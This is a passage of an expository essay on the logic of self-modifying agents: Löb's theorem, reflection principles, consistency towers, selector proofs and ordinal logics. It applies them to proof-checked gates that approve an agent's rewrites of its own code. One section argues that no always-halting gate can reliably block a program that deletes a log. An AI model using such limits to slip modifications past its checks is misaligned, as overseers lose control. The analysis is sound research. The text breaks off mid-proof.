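# Can a self-modifying agent's endorsed principles be finitely specified and checked?

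## What counts as a specification, an endorsement and a check

A self-modifying agent is a program whose possible actions include rewriting its own code. It starts with principles: claims about numbers and programs, rules of inference, and a standard for when an action is good enough. On reflection, it may accept further principles because it trusts the ones it already has. The question is whether anyone could write down, in finite form, everything the agent is committed to, and who could check the result: the agent, the successor it becomes, or an outsider.

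Logicians had proved most of the relevant theorems by 1955. Philosophers then asked what a person who accepts a theory is committed to beyond its theorems. More recently, researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have applied both bodies of work to programs that reason about their own replacements.

An agent might accept Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Numbers can stand for programs and for records of their runs, so PA is also a theory of what programs do. For example, "This program never halts" becomes a Π1 sentence of arithmetic, which means it states that every number n passes a decidable test. Here the test is whether the program is still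 running after n steps.

This agent's base theory, the principles it accepts at the start, is PA. Its commitment set is everything it accepts or would come to accept by its own standards of reflection. This set may include sentences that don't follow from PA. An obvious candidate is Con(PA), the sentence that PA proves no contradiction. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Yet it would be strange for an agent that relies on PA for every decision to have no view on whether PA is consistent.

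In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Volker Halbach (2026) states the thesis that whoever accepts a system is committed to accepting statements of its soundness, meaning that what it proves is true. The commitment is implicit because those statements do not follow from the axioms. Halbach ends up suspecting that the thesis is false. He uses "accept" to mean using a theory, as opposed to mentioning it. Someone who uses PA is willing to call its theorems true outright, not just true in a particular model, whereas someone who studies the axioms of group theory does not assert them of the world. Endorsement here means acceptance in Halbach's sense, extended to the claim that the theory is sound.

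### How a standard for action becomes a provable claim

Arithmetic has no opinion about what to do, so the agent needs a bridge from theorems to conduct. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build one out of two components. The first, the suggester, is clever but not fully trusted. After an observation o, it proposes an action a, together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the sentence

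EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default),

where EU is expected utility and the default is whatever a fixed fallback policy would do. The second component checks the proof. If the proof is valid the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default. The displayed sentence is the "target theorem", a term that Fallenstein and Soares take from Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines (programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved the rewrite useful). Nobody ever has to compute EU. The agent only needs a definition of it in the language of T. The default can be as dull as doing nothing.

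An action in this model determines both the agent's outward behaviour and its internal state afterwards. Rewriting the code and leaving it alone are therefore both ordinary actions. If the agent is considering a faster search routine, the target theorem is that the agent with the new routine will do at least as well, in expectation, as the default would have done.

The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives a simpler version, which drops the suggester and fixes the order of the proof searches. The agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility level u, starting with the highest u. It takes the first action for which PA proves a utility of at least u, and falls back on a default if no search finds a proof. A program can't always finish testing whether PA proves a statement, so a working version would have to limit the length of the proofs it looks for.

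Under either design, the agent never does worse than the default, provided that what T proves is true, because it takes only the default or an action that T proves to be at least as good. Accepting that condition means endorsing T. A human designer can do this from outside T, but an agent that tries to run the same argument within T, about a successor that also reasons in T, runs into the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They argue that it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that an agent that wants very high confidence in a property of its next version would probably use something like it.

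### What "finitely specified" can mean

The strictest reading of "finitely specified" requires a finite list of axioms. A looser one allows infinitely many axioms, so long as a program can decide whether a given sentence is among them. PA is specified in this second sense. Its induction principle is a schema, a template that yields one axiom for every formula of the language, and a program can easily recognise instances of the template. A still looser reading requires only a program that lists all the theorems, even if the list never ends; a set with such a program is computably enumerable. The loosest reading requires only a finite definition that picks out the set, whether or not any program can list it. For example, arithmetic can define the set of sentences that PA does not prove, but no program can list that set. The phrase "the true sentences of arithmetic" is short and, to most people,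 clear, but by a theorem of Tarski no formula of arithmetic defines the set.

The first three readings are nearly equivalent. A finite list is decidable. If the axioms are decidable, a program can list the theorems by going through all finite sequences of formulas, checking which are derivations, and printing the last line of each derivation. More surprisingly, a trick that William Craig published in 1953 converts such a list back into decidable axioms.

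Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, gives the proof in a paragraph. Let F(0), F(1), F(2), … be the program's list of theorems. The proof replaces each F(n) with a conjunction of n+1 copies of itself, so F(2) becomes "F(2) and F(2) and F(2)". Each new sentence is logically equivalent to the original, so the new set has exactly the same consequences. Membership in the new set is decidable because the number of copies gives a sentence's place in the list. To test a sentence, we check whether it has the form of some B repeated n+1 times, run the program as far as F(n), and compare F(n) with B. (A sentence may have this form in more than one way, but only in finitely many, so the test still halts.) Ketland reports that the philosopher Hartry Field called this "bizarre trickery", and the new axioms are indeed useless as an account of what anyone believes or why. They explain nothing and depend entirely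 on the old list. But the trick does settle whether a finite specification exists, because any set of commitments that is closed under deduction and that a program can list has a decidable set of axioms.

Reducing decidable axioms to a finite number is harder. PA has no finite axiomatization in its own language, a result Zach credits to Ryll-Nardzewski in *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*. But Kleene showed in 1952 that if new vocabulary is allowed, almost every computably enumerable theory follows from finitely many axioms. The exceptions are theories with finite models, when the language contains identity. In the construction Zach describes, some of the new symbols set up a weak arithmetic and a truth predicate for the old language, and others pick out the old axioms by their code numbers. A final axiom, which states that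 all the old axioms are true, replaces the infinite list.

For PA, a well-known extension called ACA₀ does this job. It lets the agent speak of sets of numbers as well as numbers. A single induction axiom for sets, together with axioms guaranteeing a set for every property that arithmetic can define, then replaces the whole induction schema. Simpson (2008), in *Finite axiomatisation*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, describes ACA₀ as a finitely axiomatizable conservative extension of PA. "Conservative" means that it proves no sentence in the language of arithmetic that PA does not already prove. Solovay (2002), in *finite axiomatization of an extension of PA*, notes that the same relation holds between Gödel–Bernays set theory and the standard set theory ZF. Restoring the full induction schema, for formulas that mention sets, gives the theory ACA, which is again not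 finitely axiomatizable, as Friedman (2008) pointed out in *Finite axiomatisation*, on the same list.

A finite specification can also be hard to read. Shipman, in *Infinity*, complains that the textbook finite axiomatization of ACA₀ needs a universal formula about as complex as a universal Turing machine. An outsider might well prefer the infinite schema, which fits on one line. There can still be a practical gain. *Models of Positive Truth* (2017) describes a standard way of adding a truth predicate, along with the claim that the instances of induction are true. The resulting theory is finitely axiomatizable, and some proofs become so much shorter that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the saving.

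So a commitment set has a finite specification that a machine could use exactly when it is computably enumerable. But the choice among equivalent specifications matters once the agent reasons about its own principles. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, identify a theory with the formula that defines its axioms, not with the set of its theorems, because any formal statement that a theory is sound depends on how the theory is presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes J. Barkley Rosser's definition of "provable", which counts a proof only if no smaller-numbered proof of the sentence's negation exists. In a consistent theory, this definition picks out the same theorems as the usual one, but the theory can prove its own "consistency" only when the sentence uses Rosser's definition. An agent would learn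 nothing from that proof about whether its principles are safe to use.

### The incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem

Throughout, T is a theory with decidable axioms and enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs, and □P is the arithmetical sentence "T proves P".

Gödel's first theorem: if T is consistent, there is a sentence in its language that T neither proves nor refutes. The construction uses the diagonal lemma, by which, for any property that a formula can define, one can mechanically produce a sentence that T proves equivalent to "this very sentence has the property". Applied to unprovability, the lemma gives a sentence G with

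T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G

The Gödel sentence G of a theory T satisfies T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, where ⊢ means "proves" and □G is the formal statement that T proves G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G, since T can verify any finite proof, and therefore ¬G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability. Showing that T does not refute G either requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, but Rosser's variant of the sentence removes that requirement. G is a Π1 sentence, no more complicated in form than "this program never halts".

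As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theorem is about derivability in a particular system, and anyone can make G provable by adding it as an axiom. The larger theory has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so does every further extension whose axioms remain decidable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are unprovable outright, though people often take it to.

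By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), the sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. This theorem creates a conflict between completely specifying the agent's commitments and having the agent endorse that specification.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, generalises the second. If T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The proof needs three facts about provability, the derivability conditions:

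- (D1) if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- (D2) T proves □A → □□A, which is the first condition carried out inside T;
- (D3) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), so provability respects modus ponens.

Now suppose T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Then T proves each of the following:

1. □(L → (□L → P)), by D1 applied to one half of the equivalence;
2. □L → (□□L → □P), by D3 used twice;
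3. □L → □P, since D2 gives □□L from □L;
4. □L → P, by the supposition;
5. L, because line 4 is exactly what L is equivalent to;
6. □L, by D1;
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where P is the contradiction ⊥. Con(T) is the sentence □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove ⊥.

According to Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P ("if I can prove P, it's true") only when it already proves P, so this seemingly modest assurance gives an agent reasoning in T nothing new. Halbach also gives a shorter argument, using only D1, for the weaker conclusion that no consistent theory proves □P → P for *every* P. If a theory did, it would prove □G → G for Gödel's sentence G. It already proves □G → ¬G, so it would prove ¬□G, hence G, hence □G, and be inconsistent.

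### Reflection principles, from weak to strong

A reflection principle for T is a statement that what T proves is true. A reflection step is the move from accepting T to accepting a reflection principle for T. There are several such principles, and "the agent trusts its axioms" can refer to any of them.

| Principle | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(T) | ¬□⊥ | T proves no contradiction |
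| Local reflection, Rfn(T) | □φ → φ, one axiom for each sentence φ | If T proves this sentence, it holds |
| Uniform reflection, RFN(T) | ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), one axiom for each formula φ | If T proves the formula of a given number, it holds of that number |
| Global reflection, GRfn(T) | ∀s (if s is a sentence and T proves s, then s is true) | Everything T proves is true |

Consistency is the instance of local reflection for ⊥. The difference between local and uniform reflection is less obvious. If PA is consistent, then for each number n it can prove by computation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA can also prove the general statement that it proves every such instance. But it cannot go from "each instance is provable" to "no number codes such a proof", which is Con(PA). Uniform reflection allows this kind of step for every formula. Halbach mentions Feferman's result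 that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to allowing exactly these steps, and for that reason doubts whether it is purely a statement of soundness.

Restricted versions lie in between. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can for sentences up to a fixed complexity, so a single sentence can state that every sentence T proves within that limit is true. Łełyk and Walsh record an equivalence whose lowest case is that T is consistent exactly when every Π1 sentence it proves is true. If a Π1 sentence is false, some particular number is a counterexample, and T can prove this by computation, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved the sentence. An agent that wants to rely on proofs of claims like "this program never does such-and-such" therefore needs no soundness assumption beyond Con(T). It needs a stronger one for more complex claims, such as "for every request,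 the program eventually answers".

Global reflection is the only one of the four that states full soundness in a single sentence, but to state it the agent needs a new word, "true", that its original language cannot define. How much this word adds depends on its axioms. *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) works with a theory that gives truth its usual clauses (a conjunction is true when both halves are, and so on) but keeps induction for purely arithmetical formulas. This theory is conservative over PA, meaning that it proves nothing new about numbers. Con(PA) follows readily if the agent adds the claim that everything PA proves is true. If induction is also allowed for formulas that contain the truth predicate, Halbach notes, the theory proves global reflection for PA outright, by the textbook argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true.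 In either case the agent has to add something beyond PA, and the word "true" alone is not enough.

### Four different checks

Suppose a specification is on the table. "Check it" can mean at least four jobs, of very different difficulty.

The easiest check is whether a derivation is valid. A program takes a finite sequence of formulas and confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. This is decidable for any theory with decidable axioms, however strong. The check doesn't depend on what the theorem means or whether the axioms are true, which is why the Fallenstein–Soares agent can use an untrusted suggester.

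Checking that a given principle belongs to the set is harder. If "the set" means the axioms, a program can decide membership. If it means everything that follows from them, a program can search through the proofs and will eventually confirm any principle that is a theorem, but the search may never end for one that is not. No program can decide every case if the axioms form a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic to compute what programs output. Suppose a program could. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "the program answers no for this sentence". If the program answers yes, the sentence is a theorem, but T also proves that the program answers yes, which refutes the sentence and makes T inconsistent. If the program answers no, T proves that it does and so proves the sentence, which means the program was wrong. The theory of addition without multiplication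 is complete and decidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it is too weak to represent programs in general.

Third, one might want to know that the whole set is sound. Checking consistency alone is the reverse of the previous case, because a search for contradictions will eventually expose an inconsistent theory but can never confirm a consistent one. The same search can fail to expose an unsound theory. Halbach uses the example of PA together with the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, by Gödel's second theorem, yet the added axiom is false. A program that searches the theory for contradictions will run forever and find nothing. No general procedure can confirm or refute full soundness, which by Tarski's theorem can't even be defined in arithmetic.

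One can still prove a particular theory sound by stronger means. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 by an induction that runs past the natural numbers, along an ordering of length ε₀, and PA cannot prove that this form of induction is valid. An outsider who accepts Gentzen's principle can certify the agent's base theory. But the consistency of the outsider's own theory is then unproved, so a third party who wants to check the outsider has the same problem.

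The fourth job is to check that a modified program still obeys the principles. Programs can refer to themselves. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. In practice, a programmer can write "let s be my own source code" as a line in any program, and some program does that. For example, one program takes a number and prints its own source followed by the number. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the theorem once, to obtain a self-modifying program that carries its own description. It then shows that some finite sequence of rewrites leads from this program to any source code, with the description updated at each step, so no part of the program is structurally immune to rewriting. The proof uses a trivial evaluator. A stricter one limits the paths the system actually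 takes, but not the programs reachable in principle. If anything keeps the agent's principles in place, it has to be the gate, which is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change.

The recursion theorem limits how accurate a gate can be. Suppose the principle is "never delete the log" and the gate always halts with a verdict. By the theorem, we can write a program that obtains its own source, runs the gate on it, deletes the log if the gate accepts, and leaves the log alone if the gate rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a program that breaks the principle or rejects one that keeps it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a result of this type for a gate meant to admit exactly the changes that raise an agent's score. No gate that always halts can be both sound (it never accepts a non-improvement) and complete (it never rejects a real improvement) over all proposals,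 although it can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

One way around this is for the gate to accept a change only if the proposer supplies a proof, in a fixed sound system, that the change is an improvement. This turns the fourth check into the first, so the gate always halts and never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, but it misses infinitely many real improvements that have no such proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a similar requirement for programming languages in which running programs can inspect and change themselves. Each modification must carry a proof, which makes properties of the whole system provable. The third check is still needed, because somebody has to vouch for the soundness of the proof system.

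The other way out is for the gate to score a candidate only on a bounded run. The self-referential candidate in *The Self-Improvement Problem* then scores zero, its reversal no longer counts as an improvement, and a sound search that finds at least one available improvement becomes possible. Automated research loops, with their limited compute and finite batches of candidates, already work under such bounds. But the verdict doesn't cover what the program does beyond the bound, where a principle containing "never" still applies.

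## Why a complete list cannot also be endorsed by its owner

Take an agent whose commitment set C is consistent, contains PA, and includes everything that follows from its members. Three further assumptions about this agent look harmless:

- Listing: some program e prints the members of C and nothing else.
- Recognition: the agent accepts that e prints exactly what it accepts.
- Endorsement: when the agent recognises a program as the list of what it accepts, it accepts that the list is consistent.

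No agent can satisfy all three. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence "A follows from sentences that e prints", and let Con(e) be ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is 0 = 1.

1. The agent recognises e as the list of what it accepts, by recognition.
2. So C contains Con(e), by endorsement.
3. If C contains A, it also contains □A, because e prints A after finitely many steps and PA can verify any finite computation. This is the derivability condition D1.
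4. D2 and D3 hold as well, because PA can formalise line 3 and the joining of two derivations.
5. So Gödel's second theorem applies. Since C is consistent, it does not contain Con(e).
6. Line 5 contradicts line 2.

Lines 3 and 4 depend on having a program that lists the sentences in C. Without one, a sentence might belong to C even though no finite computation shows that it does.

The derivation assumes only that C is consistent, so it also covers an agent with some false beliefs about arithmetic. An inconsistent agent meets all three assumptions because it accepts every sentence. The problem arises only for the list's owner. An outsider can hold the complete list e and believe Con(e), because the outsider's commitments may go beyond the agent's. Philosophers dispute whether the owner must endorse the list in this way, and Halbach's doubts about implicit commitment bear on that dispute.

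Con(e) is equivalent to a concrete claim that an agent could care about, namely that one particular program never halts. Rosko (2026), in *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution*, starts from a search procedure for a theory T. Given any program, the procedure looks in parallel for a halting run and for a T-proof that the program never halts, and reports whichever it finds first. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that runs this procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure reports. If the procedure reports "never halts", the program halts. If it reports an output of 0, the program outputs 1, and vice versa. Rosko shows that this program runs forever exactly when T is consistent, and the proof needs only Heyting arithmetic, a version of PA with a weaker logic. So if T is consistent, an agent that reasons in T cannot prove that this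 program never halts, although anyone outside T who trusts its consistency can immediately conclude that it doesn't.

### A tower of consistency statements

The obvious repair is to add the missing sentence. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with Con(Tₙ). A short program can list the axioms of every stage. It prints the axioms of PA and, for each n, builds a description of Tₙ and writes out Con(Tₙ). Let T_ω be the union of all the stages. Artemov (2026) uses this tower as a worked example in *Provability of Consistency*.

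If PA is sound, every stage is sound. A sound Tₙ is consistent, so Con(Tₙ) is true and Tₙ₊₁ is sound too. Assuming only that PA is consistent wouldn't be enough, because a consistent theory can refute its own consistency, and then the next stage is inconsistent. The union is also consistent, since a derivation of a contradiction uses finitely many axioms and so would already exist at some stage.

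T_ω has Con(Tₙ) as an axiom for each n, but it doesn't prove Con(T_ω). If it did, the proof would use only finitely many axioms, all of them in some Tₘ, so Tₘ would also prove Con(T_ω). Since Tₘ is part of T_ω, PA proves that Con(T_ω) implies Con(Tₘ). Tₘ would then prove Con(Tₘ), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

T_ω has a separate consistency statement for each stage, but not the single claim that every stage n is consistent. The agent therefore can't use T_ω to argue that the whole list is consistent because any contradiction would appear at some stage and every stage is consistent. If the agent comes to recognise the tower program as its own list, endorsement makes it accept Con(T_ω), so the list is no longer complete. The agent could add that sentence and continue into transfinite stages.

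A cleverer scheme for adding axioms doesn't help if a program runs it. Rosko defines an admission policy as any collection of theories that a program can list, where a program can also list each theory's axioms. A program can then list the axioms of the union, and if the union is consistent, its consistency is a truth that it does not prove. Adding that truth gives a longer policy of the same kind, and the argument doesn't depend on how a policy orders or labels its stages.

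An agent that has moved up from T₀ to T₁ accepts Con(T₀) but can't prove that T₀ left it undecided. Rosko proves that the statement "T₀ neither proves nor refutes Con(T₀)" is equivalent to Con(T₁), which T₁ can't prove. The agent can prove in T₁ that T₀ does not prove Con(T₀), but it needs T₂ to prove that T₀ does not refute it.

### Which truths a sound list can contain

The conflict so far depends on a single sentence. *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary* (Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, 2026) shows how much else a program-listed agent must miss, even if it never reflects on itself. The result applies to any predicate K meant to represent knowledge, and it doesn't assume that K is closed under deduction. It requires that a program list the members of K, that every member be true, and that K contain every true sentence of some class Γ whose membership a program can decide. The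 paper calls this combination "recursive self-identification", referring to the match between K and the truth within Γ. The name is a little misleading, since no agent has to recognise anything.

Such a K exists exactly when the true sentences of Γ are computably enumerable. If K exists, running the program that lists it and keeping only the sentences in Γ produces a list of all the truths in Γ. Conversely, if a program lists the truths in Γ, that list can serve as K. Cantone and colleagues call the theorem organisational and not deep. The substantive work is finding out which classes qualify.

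A Σ1 sentence is a claim that some number passes a decidable test, such as "this program halts". If the claim is true, a search will eventually find such a number, which is a finite certificate that anyone can check. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so if PA is sound, its theorems are an example of such a K.

Π1 sentences, such as "this program never halts", don't qualify. Suppose K had all the required properties for them. K contains a sentence when its program eventually prints it, so "K does not contain s" is a Π1 claim: at every step, the program has not yet printed s. The diagonal lemma therefore supplies a Π1 sentence G with

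G ↔ K does not contain G.

If K contained G, then G would be true, because K contains only truths, and so K would not contain G. Hence K does not contain G. This is what G states, so G is true. But K contains every true Π1 sentence, so it contains G, which is a contradiction.

Cantone and colleagues show that this result is equivalent to Gödel's first theorem for sound theories. They also show that existential classes with more alternations of "some" and "every" fail for a different reason. The truths in those classes are too complex for any program to list.

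An agent can have a correct and complete list of the programs that halt, but not of the programs that never halt, and a principle of the form "never do X" is a claim of the second kind. Any particular truth can still be listed. For example, the class whose only member is Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, has a complete list with one item. Cantone and colleagues rule out only a single mechanical list of all arithmetical truths, and leave open whether each of those truths might have some convincing argument behind it.

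An agent with modest commitments can still have a complete list of them. For example, the theorems of PA are computably enumerable, even though they omit many truths. But endorsing each list commits the agent to something outside it. The proposed ways around this try to let the agent endorse its list without going beyond it.

### Describing the axioms differently

Con(e) depends on how the agent describes its axioms, so one idea is to change the description. Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, constructed a description of PA's axioms under which PA proves the corresponding consistency sentence. The description takes the axioms in order and counts an axiom only if it and all the earlier ones are consistent together. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so the description picks out exactly PA's axioms. PA proves that the counted axioms are consistent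 as follows. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Since the last one used was counted, it and all the earlier axioms are consistent together, so no contradiction can follow from them.

Feferman's description would work equally well for an inconsistent extension of PA. It would count only the axioms that come before the first contradiction, and those are consistent. PA can't prove that Feferman's description agrees with the ordinary one, because it would then prove Con(PA). As *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) explains, the second theorem fails here because D2, the step from □A to □□A, fails.

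The description isn't a program for listing the axioms, either. To confirm that an axiom counts, someone would have to check infinitely many derivations and find no contradiction. An agent that knows its principles only under this description therefore cannot recognize them in the required sense. If it also accepts that some ordinary program lists the same axioms, the conflict returns. *My route to arithmetization* recounts how Feferman used the construction to show that PA can interpret the theory consisting of PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent.

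*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a much cruder example, which defines "provable*" as "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1", so that 0 = 1 is trivially not provable*. Grobner notes a debate, to which Michael Detlefsen contributed most, about whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of formal provability or are one convenient way to formalise it. The agent doesn't need to settle this debate, because a consistency proof that uses provable* is as empty as the one that uses Rosser's definition.

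### Theories weak enough to vouch for themselves

Adding an axiom of self-consistency directly to PA makes the resulting theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A equivalent to "PA together with A is consistent". If the agent adds A as an axiom, its new theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Dan Willard found weaker theories that remain consistent when such an axiom is added. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) brings these results together. Some of the theories prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. They can prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a style of proof that breaks formulas into parts and restricts the use of earlier theorems as lemmas. The theories that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens,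 do not even prove that every number has a successor. Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris showed that natural theories which do prove this can't prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) reaches a similar result by a different construction.

The derivation of the conflict does not apply to these theories, because they do not contain PA. An agent could have listing, recognition and endorsement together if it gave up enough arithmetic. That would be a serious limitation for an agent that reasons about its own code, because such reasoning naturally assumes that a running program always has a next step. The agent's proof of its own consistency would also give it little reassurance. In Willard's systems self-consistency is an axiom, so the proof is one line long, and someone still has to show from outside the system that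 adding the axiom did not introduce an inconsistency.

### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

Artemov keeps PA and the ordinary notion of proof, and argues that Con(PA) was the wrong sentence to try to prove. On his account, the consistency of PA is a series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. Con(PA) replaces the series with one sentence about all numbers, and he considers that sentence too strong. PA has nonstandard models, which satisfy its axioms but contain extra elements beyond the natural numbers. In some of them, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, although no real derivation corresponds to it.

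To prove a series, Artemov uses a selector proof. This consists of a computable function s, which turns each number n into a PA-proof of the nth claim, and a single PA-proof that s always succeeds:

PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x) is a PA-proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1).

Artemov's function takes a derivation and computes a bound on the complexity of its formulas. Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to that bound. The function then builds a proof that every line of the derivation is true in this limited sense, so the last line isn't 0 = 1. Artemov's earlier *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why he wants an explicit function and not just a proof that each claim is provable. Deriving the individual claims from such a proof takes a further assumption about PA. The tower has a selector proof too. Given a derivation in T_ω, the selector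 function finds a stage n that contains all its axioms and cites Con(Tₙ).

Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency, and that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI is gone. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much a selector proof proves. Gadsby (2025) shows in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). If W is T itself, this condition holds trivially. Artemov gives an example of a trivial selector function. If x codes a proof of a contradiction, the function derives the desired claim from the contradiction; otherwise, it verifies by computation that x does not code such a proof. PA proves that this function always succeeds, and the same method works for an inconsistent theory. Artemov excludes it by requiring that a selector come from a genuine mathematical argument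 for consistency. He admits that this is an informal judgment, but replies that anyone who takes Con(PA) and not Rosser's version to express consistency makes a similar one.

Grobner extends the good kind of selector to set theory and places selector proofs "just below" uniform reflection. These proofs yield neither Con(T) nor a general step from "T proves A" to A, and an agent that wants to act on its proofs needs that step in at least some cases. Suppose the agent has proved in T that a successor never deletes the log, and the successor then deletes it. T is then inconsistent, so some derivation d in T ends in a contradiction. The selector still turns d into a T-proof that d does not end in a contradiction, but an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so having the selector in advance did not rule out this case.

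By Gadsby's criterion, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so an agent at T₀ also can't use one to vouch for a successor at T₁, the first step up the tower. Gadsby shows that selector proofs about selector proofs add nothing. If "accepting consistency" means having a selector proof, then listing, recognition and endorsement are compatible, but only because endorsement no longer requires the agent to accept anything beyond PA.

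### Where the later views give way

An agent that keeps PA and the ordinary meaning of consistency must give up or weaken listing, endorsement or recognition. If no finite list contains every commitment, the agent gives up listing. It can endorse whatever it has recognised so far, but no program lists everything it would come to accept. If one finite rule generates the commitments, the agent keeps the program but can endorse only what the rule has already produced, not its entire output. If the agent is a finite program but cannot know which one, it loses recognition and can keep listing and endorsement.

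The proposals from agent foundations mostly weaken endorsement. An agent that approves its successors by proof gives them less than full trust in its own theory. Accounts based on expected utility and probability replace the derivation's outright acceptance with a degree of confidence or a motive to keep one's present values. An agent that checks each change only within limits can settle for the claim that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction. Gödel's theorem allows this, and Rosko cites Pavel Pudlák's results showing that suitable finitely axiomatized theories have short proofs of such claims about themselves.

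## The view that no finite list contains every commitment

An agent that recognises the tower program as its own list has to accept Con(T_ω), which takes it beyond T_ω. One response is that this process never ends. On this view, the agent's starting axioms and its habit of trusting them can both be written down, but no program lists everything this habit would lead it to accept.

Franzén writes in *Transfinite Progressions* (2004) that the idea of adding consistency statements without end arose naturally when Gödel's theorem first appeared. Turing treated it systematically in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). In a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, Feferman added the philosophical claim that accepting the starting theory makes the larger theories implicitly acceptable too.

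The argument for this view resolves the conflict between listing, recognition and endorsement by giving up listing. An agent that can knowingly stand behind a consistent list of commitments would also stand behind the statement that the list is consistent, but no such list includes that statement.

The argument's weak point is the word "knowingly", because it rules out only complete lists that the agent recognises. The same gap matters for Lucas's and Penrose's arguments that minds are not machines. Seeing how far recognised reflection could go requires a way to continue past every finite stage.

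### Ordinals and their notations

Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all of 0, 1, 2, … is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first after all of those is ω·2. Similarly, ω² is the first after all of ω, ω·2, ω·3, …, and ω^ω is the first after all of ω, ω², ω³ and so on. Every ordinal is zero, a successor (one step past another ordinal) or a limit (the first ordinal after an endless rising sequence).

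Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A descent from ω, for example, first reaches some finite number, and only finitely many steps can follow. An order with this property is called a well-order. This property makes it safe to build theories in stages. The construction starts with PA, adds a consistency statement at each successor, and takes the union of the earlier theories at each limit. If some stage were unsound, there would be a first unsound stage. If PA is sound, that stage couldn't be PA. It couldn't be a successor, for the same reason as in the finite tower, or a limit, because a union of sound theories is sound.

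An agent can't write an infinite position into an axiom, though. To state Con(T), it needs a finite description of T's axioms, and at stage ω this means a program that generates all the earlier stages. An ordinal notation is a finite code containing such instructions. Kleene's system, called O, has three rules:

- zero has a notation;
- if a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one;
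- if a program e outputs an endless rising sequence of notations, lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal after all of them.

Each ordinal notation a determines a theory T_a. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as any uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each representation of an ordinal.

A finite number has only one notation in O, but ω has infinitely many. One program outputs 0, 1, 2, …, another outputs only the even numbers, and a third runs an irrelevant test before each output. The choice of program makes no difference at ω, since they all lead to the same union of finite stages. It does make a difference at ω+1, because the new axiom uses the program to describe that union. Turing saw that two such axioms can have different consequences, and he used this to obtain his main result.

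### Every true Π1 sentence at stage ω+1

For every true Π1 sentence θ, there is a notation for ω+1 whose theory proves θ. A simple program can compute that notation from θ. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern proof in a few lines.

Let θ state that every number passes a given decidable test. Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program e that can use its own code. On input n, e tests the numbers from 0 to n and outputs the notation for n if they all pass, or suc(lim(e)) if any fails.

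If θ is true, no number ever fails. The program outputs 0, 1, 2, …, so lim(e) is a correct notation for ω, if an odd one. Call its theory U. The theory at suc(lim(e)) is then U + Con(U), and it proves θ like this:

1. Suppose θ is false, so some number m fails the test.
2. On input m, the program outputs suc(lim(e)), so U + Con(U) is one of the theories whose union is U.
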